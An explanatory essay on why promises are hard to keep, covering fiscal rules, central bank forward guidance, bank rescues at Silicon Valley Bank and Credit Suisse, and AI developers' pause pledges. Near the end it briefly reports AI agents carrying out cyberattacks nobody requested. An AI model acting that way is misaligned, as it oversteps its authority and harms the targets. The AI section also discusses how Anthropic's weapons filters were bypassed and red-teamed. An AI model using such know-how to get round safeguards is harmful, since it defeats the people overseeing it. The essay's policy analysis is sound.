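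That result is consistent with a real effect, but the evidence cannot reliably distinguish the effect from zero. The result may also obscure differences between strong and weak rules. Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues (2023) studied EU countries from 1998 to 2019 and found that merely having a national fiscal rule made no apparent difference to compliance with the EU's rules. Countries that had well-designed national rules and kept them complied more often with the EU's rules, though voters' preferences could also explain this.

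### Creative accounting

A government under a numerical limit can change its spending or change what it reports. Suppose it borrows €1 billion to cover the losses of a state railway. If it records the payment as a subsidy, the deficit and the debt both rise by €1 billion. If it claims to be buying shares that will earn a market return, the debt rises by the same amount but the deficit does not change. Statisticians call the gap a stock-flow adjustment:

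change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

Some adjustments have innocent causes, such as exchange rate changes or the timing of payments, and these should roughly cancel out over the years. In a 2003 model by the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti, governments use deliberate adjustments more when a rule is harder to keep, as in a recession, and less when they have more to lose from being caught.

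Von Hagen and Wolff tested this idea on the 15 countries that then made up the EU. If governments were using adjustments to hide deficits, large adjustments should coincide with low reported deficits. The correlation was practically zero (−0.03) from 1980 to 1997, but −0.53 from 1998 to 2003, when the Stability and Growth Pact was in force. In a fuller statistical model, each extra point of adjustment was associated with a reported deficit about a quarter of a point lower. The link was strongest for the part of the deficit that comes from recessions, as Milesi-Ferretti had predicted.

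A country that uses a budget surplus to buy assets would produce the same pattern without hiding anything. Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg had done this, but leaving them out barely changed the result. Six years is a short period, but the timing makes deliberate accounting a likely explanation. The data also suggest that debt grew more slowly after 1997, so the limit may have changed how much governments borrowed as well as how they recorded it.

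### Who enforces the rule

American states offer a better comparison than countries because they share a currency and a federal constitution but have different budget rules. *Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits* (Bohn and Inman, 1996) compared 47 states. Rules requiring a balanced budget at the end of the year reduced deficits, but only if they were in the state's constitution and an elected state supreme court enforced them, while rules that required only a balanced plan at the start of the year had no significant effect. States with the effective rules cut spending rather than raising taxes, and saved the money for bad years.

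*Balanced Budget Rules Work Only if Strictly Interpreted and Enforced* (NBER, 1997) summarises Inman's later work, which found that between 1970 and 1991 a rule against carrying a deficit into the next year improved a state's budget by about $100 per resident, or 6 per cent of average spending. The rule also reduced the chance of ending the year in deficit from one in four to one in ten. Among states with such a rule, budgets were $96 per resident stronger in the 21 with an elected supreme court than in the 15 where politicians appointed the judges.

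Elected judges do not owe their jobs to the legislators or governor whose budget is in dispute, which could explain the difference. But voters in states that elect judges may also watch politicians more closely. Findings on creative accounting also differ. Bohn and Inman found little sign that strict rules pushed deficits into other accounts. Later work by Chaney, Copley and Stone, cited in *The behavior of U.S. states' debts and deficits*, found that states under budget pressure put too little into their pension funds.

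Inman concluded in 1997 that the EU's limits lacked effective enforcement because the Commission had wide discretion, the penalties were weak, and the treaty barred the European Court of Justice from reviewing breaches. The ministers' decision on France and Germany in 2003 supported his conclusion.

Many governments have since set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that assess budgets in public. There were 54 by the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Alonso and colleagues found that 78 per cent of them monitor fiscal rules. Unlike an independent central bank, a council usually makes no decisions. Some governments must use its forecasts or explain why they have not, but few must use them in all cases. EU countries that set up their councils before 2011 have complied with the EU's rules about 20 percentage points more often than the rest. This is weak evidence that councils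 work, because countries that care about deficits are more likely to set one up early.

A council can still make it riskier for a government to avoid scrutiny. In September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts after declining a forecast from its council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Interest rates on government bonds jumped, and within four weeks the prime minister had dismissed the finance minister and the government had dropped most of the cuts. Investors probably worried more about the unfunded cuts than about the missing forecast, but without a forecast ministers found it harder to reassure them. A 2024 law lets the council publish its own assessment if a government announces large tax or spending changes without asking for one, but the council still cannot block the changes.

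## 1998 to 2026: promises about what to do in a crisis

People can see every year whether a government keeps its fiscal rule, but a promise about a rare crisis can go untested for decades, which leaves them little past conduct to judge it by. Keeping the promise may also be very damaging when the crisis comes. Central banks have promised to keep interest rates low for unusually long after a deep slump, and governments have promised not to rescue failing banks.

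### When interest rates reach zero

A central bank normally fights a slump by cutting its interest rate, but it cannot cut the rate far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Suppose full employment requires a real rate of −2 per cent. If people expect stable prices, the bank can lower the real rate only to about zero, and the slump continues. If they expect 2 per cent inflation, an interest rate of zero gives the required real rate.

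Japan's interest rates were close to zero by the late 1990s. Krugman (1998), in *It's Baaack! Japan's Slump and the Return of the Liquidity Trap*, argued that creating more money has no effect when rates are this low if people expect the central bank to withdraw it once prices start to rise. Central banks usually struggle to convince people that they will keep inflation low, but in Japan people were too sure of it. Krugman therefore wanted the bank to "credibly promise to be irresponsible" by letting prices rise.

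Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, worked out how much inflation to promise. In their main example, the real interest rate needed for full employment drops from 4 to −2 per cent and has a one in ten chance of returning to normal each quarter. If the central bank aims for zero inflation throughout, output falls 14 per cent below its potential and prices fall by 10 per cent a year. The slump is so deep because people expect prices to keep falling, which raises the real interest rate and reduces spending further.

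The best plan is to keep the interest rate at zero for a while after the economy recovers, which allows a small boom and slightly higher inflation. If the slump lasts 15 quarters, the bank waits another five before raising rates. People who expect the boom spend more during the slump, which prevents most of the damage. The table gives the loss to society under each policy, with the loss under a zero-inflation target set at 100.

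| Policy | Loss |
|---|---|
| Inflation target of 0% | 100 |
| Inflation target of 1% | 24 |
| Inflation target of 2% | 32 |
| Fixed target for the price level | 0.07 |
| Best plan if the bank could commit to it | 0.04 |

A central bank with a price-level target has to make up for past misses. If the target is 100 and prices fall to 97, the bank must later raise them by about 3 per cent. A bank with an inflation target does not make up for past misses. A 2 per cent inflation target prevents the slump in this example, but the country also has 2 per cent inflation in every normal year.

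Once the slump is over, the promise of a boom has already helped, and the boom itself would only do harm. A bank with discretion would therefore go straight to zero inflation, and if people foresaw this, the economy would suffer the 14 per cent slump. Eggertsson and Woodford trace this to the problem Kydland and Prescott identified, although here discretion produces too little inflation.

The tiny losses in the last two rows of the table depend on everyone understanding and believing a promise about interest rates years ahead. Later research found that models of this type exaggerate how strongly people respond to such promises. Krugman, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, also came to doubt the remedy for Japan. In 1998 he had assumed that the economy would eventually return to normal. If the economy permanently needs a negative real interest rate, there may be no later boom for the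 central bank to promise.

### Making the promise believable

People would rarely see a bank follow a rule that applies only in slumps. Eggertsson and Woodford therefore recommended a price-level target that the bank also follows in good years, so people can watch it correct its misses. The bank also has to explain which rule it is following, because its conduct in normal times isn't enough to show this. Eggertsson and Woodford describe another rule that gives identical results until interest rates reach zero, but then requires the bank to push prices down during the recovery, which would be even worse than a zero-inflation target.

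The Bank of Japan made a vaguer promise in April 1999, when it said it would keep its interest rate at zero until concerns about deflation had gone. It raised the rate in August 2000, while prices were still falling, and reversed the increase early the next year. The bank alone judged whether the concerns had gone, so nobody could prove it had broken its promise.

A central bank can also make breaking its promise expensive. If it buys long-term bonds at prices that make sense only if interest rates stay low, it loses money by raising rates early. Eggertsson and Woodford thought buying foreign currency would work better, because the bank would then lose money if it failed to create the promised inflation and its own currency rose in value.

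Experience since 2022 suggests that such losses are a weak deterrent. The Federal Reserve had bought trillions of dollars of bonds, but it still raised rates steeply when inflation surged, and it lost about $114 billion in 2023. It can set these losses against future profits, so its officials have very little reason to avoid them.

### Forecasts and promises

Forward guidance is what a central bank says about its future interest rates. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divides it into two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of what the bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance is a binding promise. Its name refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied to a mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

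A forecast of low rates and a promise of low rates can have opposite effects. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates exceptionally low until late 2014. If this was a forecast, it meant the Fed expected the economy to stay weak until then, which was a reason to spend less. If it was a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery, it was a reason to spend more. The Fed did not make clear which it meant.

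Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters reacted to Federal Reserve announcements between 1994 and 2007. When an announcement led investors to expect higher interest rates, forecasters predicted lower unemployment. Tighter policy alone should raise unemployment, so the forecasters were apparently treating the announcements as news about the economy. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) later attributed this pattern almost entirely to Delphic guidance, but left open whether the Fed had also managed to communicate some Odyssean promises.

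Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper and was then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, wanted a clearer promise. He proposed keeping the rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected inflation rose above 3 per cent. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) adopted a similar policy, with thresholds of 6.5 per cent for unemployment and 2.5 per cent for inflation forecast one to two years ahead.

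The policy committed the bank to less than it seemed to. In its statement, the bank said only that it "currently anticipates" low rates until then, and that it would also consider other information. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, Ben Bernanke called the numbers "thresholds, not triggers", so crossing one would not automatically lead to a rate increase. The bank had therefore not said how it would behave after a recovery, which is when Eggertsson and Woodford's promise has to hold.

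Unemployment had fallen to 6.7 per cent by March 2014, and the Federal Reserve (2014) replaced the thresholds with a promise to consider a wide range of information, saying that its intentions had not changed. One member of the committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the statement because he thought the new wording made the bank's commitment to raise inflation to 2 per cent less credible. The bank first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 per cent. It had kept its promise, but it had little reason to raise them sooner because inflation had been below target for most of that time.

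### The Federal Reserve's 2020 framework

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a strategy closer to the one economists had recommended. English and Sack (2024) identify two main changes in *Challenges Around the Fed's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation*. The Fed would aim for inflation that averaged 2 per cent over time, so after years of low inflation it would try to exceed 2 per cent for a while. It would also respond to "shortfalls" from maximum employment and no longer treat unusually high employment as a problem in itself.

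The bank did not say how many years it would average inflation over, or how far above 2 per cent it would let inflation rise. That September it promised to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum level, inflation had reached 2 per cent, and inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent moderately for some time.

Inflation passed 2 per cent in the spring of 2021. In December the Federal Reserve acknowledged that inflation had been above 2 per cent for some time, but said it would keep interest rates near zero until employment met the condition it had set. By the time it raised rates in March 2022, unemployment was below 4 per cent, according to Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* (2025).

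Economists disagree about how much the framework contributed to the delay. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, studied the bank's documents and concluded that neither of the two main changes mattered much. They put more blame on subtler changes, including a new reluctance to act before inflation appeared. But Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimated that after 2020 the bank responded to average inflation rather than current inflation, which in their model delays its response to a surge in demand. Eggertsson and Kohn, in *The inflation surge of the 2020s*, blamed both the framework and the promises about interest rates, although Eggertsson had helped make the original case for such promises.

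The December 2021 statement supports Romer and Romer's view, because the promise's inflation condition had already been met and only its employment condition remained. Given their mistaken forecasts, officials might have waited even without the promise.

The Federal Reserve raised rates too late, whereas the danger according to the theory of time inconsistency was that it would raise them too soon. It was late partly because its promise was designed for a slump with low inflation and had no clear exception for a surge in inflation. A limit on forecast inflation, like the one in 2012, would have helped little, since in September 2021 officials still forecast inflation of only 2.2 per cent for 2022. A limit on actual inflation would have released the bank from its promise months earlier.

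The Federal Reserve unanimously revised the framework in August 2025 (*Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement*, 2025). The revision removed the plan to make up for low inflation, the focus on very low interest rates, and the policy of responding only to employment shortfalls, according to the blog post *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement*.

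Dropping a strategy that had worked badly was reasonable, but it will make a similar promise harder to believe in the next slump. A promise of catch-up inflation helps only if people expect the bank to keep it for several years, and the bank kept this strategy for only five. Congress could make such a promise more durable by writing a price-level target into law, but a law would also have made the strategy harder to abandon when inflation surged.

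### Why governments rescue banks

Governments also find it hard to keep a promise not to rescue banks. Banks borrow for short periods and invest for long ones, so they run short of cash if their lenders all want to be repaid at once. A government wants banks to expect no help so that they hold more cash. But once banks have taken the risk and a crisis comes, letting them fail may do more harm than rescuing them.

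Farhi and Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) showed that this temptation grows when many banks take the same risk. Some forms of help, such as very low interest rates, affect the whole economy, so much of their cost is the same whether two banks need help or ten.

In an example with invented numbers, there are ten banks and a crisis comes one year in ten. A bank can earn an extra $100 million a year by holding less cash, but it will then fail in a crisis unless the government helps. Each failure costs society $3 billion, of which the bank's owners lose $2 billion. A rescue costs $20 billion, no matter how many banks it saves.

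If two banks take the risk and fail, the government lets them, because their failure costs $6 billion and a rescue would cost $20 billion. If all ten take it, letting them fail would cost $30 billion, so the government rescues them. A bank that expects the others to be careful will be careful too, because gambling would gain it $100 million a year but lose it an average of $200 million. If it expects the others to gamble, it can collect the $100 million without risk, because the government would rescue it. Either expectation comes true if all the banks share it. When all ten gamble, they gain a total of $1 billion a year, while rescues cost the government an average of $2 billion a year.

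Farhi and Tirole also found that banks want their crises to coincide, because a bank that gets into trouble alone is less likely to receive help. Breaking up large banks does not solve this problem, since twenty small banks can take the same risk as ten large ones. They propose making banks hold enough cash or limit their short-term borrowing. If supervision is expensive, it should focus on the banks the government would be most tempted to save. In the example, a cash requirement for only four banks is enough. At most six others could then gamble. The government would not spend $20 billion to avoid losses of $18 billion, so none of them would take the risk.

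### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments promised to stop rescuing banks. When President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, he said there would be no more taxpayer-funded bailouts. The act restricted emergency lending to individual firms. An older law already required the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits up to $250,000, to handle a failed bank in whatever way cost its insurance fund the least.

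Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and said that uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week, and perhaps more as the FDIC sold the bank's assets.

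Two days later, the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day. The law allowed this if two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommended it and the treasury secretary, after consulting the president, found that the usual method of handling a failed bank would threaten the financial system. Officials said they were protecting public confidence in banks, and they feared runs at other banks. That morning Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, had said in a television interview that the government would not repeat the bailouts of 2008.

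Yellen was talking about owners and investors, and in that sense the government kept the promise. Shareholders lost their money and senior managers lost their jobs. But the government also protected deposits above the insurance limit at the two banks. The FDIC first estimated the cost of this at about $16 billion, and charged it to other banks through a special levy.

Farhi and Tirole's argument helps explain why. American banks had unrealised losses of about $620 billion on their bonds and other securities at the end of 2022, which meant that many had taken a similar risk. The Federal Reserve also offered all banks loans against government bonds at face value, even if the bonds were worth much less. This helped banks that had not failed, as very low interest rates do in Farhi and Tirole's model.

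The legal limit was weak because the officials who wanted an exception could also approve it. A stricter law might not have helped, since Congress could have changed it under the same pressure. Stronger cash requirements would have reduced the temptation to make an exception. The Federal Reserve had exempted banks of this size from its full liquidity rule in 2019. It later estimated that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the requirement in December 2022. But even a bank that met the rule would have run out of cash if depositors had tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days.

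The government could instead drop the part of the promise it is least likely to keep. In May 2023 the FDIC suggested insuring much larger sums in the accounts that businesses use for wages and bills. Banks would pay for that protection in advance.

### Credit Suisse

Switzerland had prepared more thoroughly. Its laws required its largest banks to issue bonds that the regulator could turn into shares if a bank failed, so that investors rather than taxpayers would provide new capital. Credit Suisse had more than 50 billion francs of these bonds outstanding when its customers began a run in March 2023, and the regulator had a plan ready for using them.

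The government did not use the plan. On 19 March it arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. It promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed 100 billion francs of central bank loans. It used emergency powers to do this and changed the law so that shareholders could not vote on the sale. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, denied that this was a bailout. She later said that following the official plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

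The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, later concluded that the plan was a workable alternative. But no country had used such a plan on a bank of this size, and officials had one weekend to decide whether to be the first. Setting aside the bonds was not enough, because officials did not trust the procedure for using them.

Switzerland also lacked a permanent law allowing the state to guarantee large central bank loans to a bank during its rescue or restructuring. The government had proposed one in 2022, but parliament had not yet passed it. The law would have made the official plan less risky, because a restructured bank still needs cash if customers keep leaving.

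Taxpayers lost nothing, since UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023. Investors in a riskier class of Credit Suisse bonds lost about 16 billion francs, although shareholders, who normally lose money first, received 3 billion. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had cancelled those bonds unlawfully, and the regulator appealed. If the ruling stands, officials may be more reluctant to impose losses on bondholders in the next crisis.

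The takeover also made a future promise harder to keep. UBS now has assets worth roughly twice Switzerland's annual output, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. In June 2025 the government proposed making UBS hold about $26 billion more in capital to support its foreign subsidiaries. The extra capital would let shareholders absorb more losses before a government had to choose between a rescue and an untried plan. UBS called the proposal excessive.

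## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' pledges to pause

Some AI companies have also promised how they will respond to future dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the best-known promise in September 2023, when it pledged to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it, but delayed training its next model nine months later.

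### How an if-then policy works

Anthropic's pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of conditional commitments, or promises of the form "if X happens, we will do Y". The company named a capability threshold, something a model could do that would make it dangerous, and the safeguards such a model would need. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause until they were.

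Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They also include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters.

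Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its 2023 models needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model past the weapons threshold would need ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It expected that no single company could implement some of the safeguards at those levels alone, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

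### The pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized the company's 2023 pledge as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. Anthropic's example was a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself could help prevent the catastrophe.

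Version 2, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this exception, which Anthropic placed in a footnote, made all its commitments conditional in principle.

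The change mattered because developers face rivals with weaker safeguards far more often than imminent catastrophes, and a pause would hurt Anthropic most when it has such a rival.

Anthropic relaxed some smaller promises too. In 2024 it allowed six months of improvements to a model between full rounds of testing, up from three, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

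In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model was below the weapons threshold, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Because the safeguards were ready, it did not have to pause. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the standard for protecting its models from theft. The old text explicitly exempted only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text exempted theft by all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters. The argument is reasonable, but a company that writes its own standard can make it easier to meet shortly before it applies.

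Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and later led the writing of version 3 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the old policy with making Claude's filters much harder to defeat. That work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a public goal.

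Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned this success in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He estimated that anyone could bypass almost any model's safeguards with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. A researcher whose team had defeated Anthropic's filters for biological weapons replied that doing so had taken about 40 hours, and that the team's report had led to a fix. The policy therefore seems to have produced a real but not very strong safeguard.

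### What version 3 still promises

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards, including protection against theft by well-resourced states, are now recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals had none, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

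Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, but only for a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one associated with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its work? |
|---|---|---|
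| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
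| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Karnofsky says these promises mostly signal the company's intentions, and that both their benefits and drawbacks are small.

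Some of Anthropic's other promises do not depend on competitors. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that case depends heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

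Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system that found at least as many ways around Anthropic's weapons filters as paid outside researchers did. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, thought from the start that it was achievable, and judged the result itself.

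Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's official page on 2 December. Since February the company has added that it may consider pausing even when none of the listed situations applies. It has also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4 also changed how Anthropic decides whether AI has sped up research enough to cross the threshold. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, keeping AI progress at its usual speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, since progress might simply continue at that speed. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. The remaining promises to delay and the requirement for an outside review depend on that definition.

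### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pledge

Karnofsky had argued for the change for a year. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would not stop anyone else, and that some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Anthropic argues similarly in the policy that developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, while more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

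Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting. The evidence about a model can remain in what he calls a "grey zone", where the company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after paying for a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models made biological attacks much more likely. He thought a company that stopped work at such a point would seem to be raising a false alarm.

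Binding promises are also hard to write well. Anthropic had chosen safeguards for future models based on what would make the risk low, without considering whether it could achieve them in time. People generally understood ASL-4 and above to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need this within two years. But RAND, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest security level it had defined. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve the necessary security in time without stopping development, perhaps for years.

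In his experience, a goal that looked impossible did not make people work harder. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could try projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster by trying to beat his own record than the world record. A promise can also misdirect effort. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic worked hard on limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, and he worried that it had neglected many duller security improvements.

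His strongest argument is that Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold for a pause. If the answer could halt the company for years, the people deciding have an incentive to conclude that the model falls short of the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach convenient ones. He was arguing for a change he wanted, but his account is more believable because few employees would volunteer this about their own company.

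This problem could also be a reason to give the decision to someone else. Version 3 takes only a small step towards that. An outside reviewer can publicly disagree with a Risk Report, but Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy usually decide whether to go ahead.

Anthropic could have waited until it needed to use the exception in version 2. Karnofsky thought waiting would send a worse message, because other developers would learn that a company can drop a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy earlier and explain why.

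He also denied that he and METR had ever intended such policies to make one company stop while others carried on. METR's 2023 essay proposing them had included an exception for this case. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making it easy to think it was binding itself "to the mast", the image that also gave Odyssean guidance its name. He still believes that it might one day be right for Anthropic to pause alone, but he does not think he can define the circumstances in advance, because they depend on the political climate and on what evidence would persuade people.

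### The people who relied on the pledge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Habryka complained that some people had taken jobs at Anthropic, and others had held back from opposing it, because the pledge led them to expect the company to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Adopting a better policy in 2026 does not undo those earlier decisions.

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had replied for years that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would have to change the standard. Employees dismissed this and told him to trust the company's security experts.

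He thought this confidence had misled people outside the company too. Some told him that America had to build advanced AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He also believed that people worried about AI had spent years on capability tests and conditional promises when they should have been asking governments to slow AI down immediately.

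Habryka also argued with Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended. Some years earlier, Hubinger had answered a sceptic by pointing out that the policy clearly stated when the company would pause. After version 3, he said he had been describing the text and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. He added that the approach had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, and that this now looked extremely unlikely.

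Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is partly fair. Although Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, people who asked whether it would really pause wanted to know what it would do, and they could not learn that from the text alone. The comparison is less fair on timing, because Anthropic changed the policy before it needed to pause, whereas the website waits until it has something to gain.

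Karnofsky answered the general complaint by saying that changing the policy had taken a year of hard work, so Anthropic could not simply revise it whenever it liked. But his defence also helps the critics, because he admits that he does not believe a policy like this will make any leading AI company pause by itself for long. If that was already true in 2023, people who relied on the pledge were mistaken to do so, and Anthropic did too little to correct them.

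### The choice between three options

Williams and Freund compare three courses open to Anthropic in 2026. It could have kept the pledge and paused when its safeguards fell short, but by its own reasoning it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception instead of pausing, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger from its rivals' models, even if they added a lot. The third course, which Anthropic took, was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks.

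They preferred the last course, although their first reaction to version 3 had been rather negative. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not carry out. They had already considered a pause unlikely, so they thought less had been lost than other critics did.

Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a well-known pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas reporting a high risk will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without publishing anything like its Risk Reports.

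The comparison leaves out a smaller pledge that Anthropic could have made, to pause for a fixed period, such as two months, whenever a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Such a pause would not have kept the risk low by itself, but the company could have honored the pledge, and its staff would have been under less pressure to judge models harmless. Williams and Freund do suggest other modest promises, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals.

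### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

Eleven other companies had published policies similar to Anthropic's by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies later explicitly allowed for the possibility that rivals might have weaker safeguards.

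In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model with the most dangerous capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it also said it could reduce its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

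The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a looser exception. The company argued that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer adopts them. It therefore recommended those safeguards to the whole industry, and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. A year later Anthropic took much the same position in version 3 of its own policy.

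OpenAI's exception has the most conditions. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's should prevent two companies from each citing the other as a reason to keep lowering its standards. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and outsiders cannot easily compare two companies' safeguards.

OpenAI had made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values and took safety seriously if that project came close to building AI that outperformed people at most valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

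A promise to help a rival would avoid the problem of stopping while others race ahead, at least between the two companies. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, just as that rival was about to beat it to an extremely valuable product. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google.

### Anthropic's delays in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

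Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He reported in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that this work had begun, and announced further steps.

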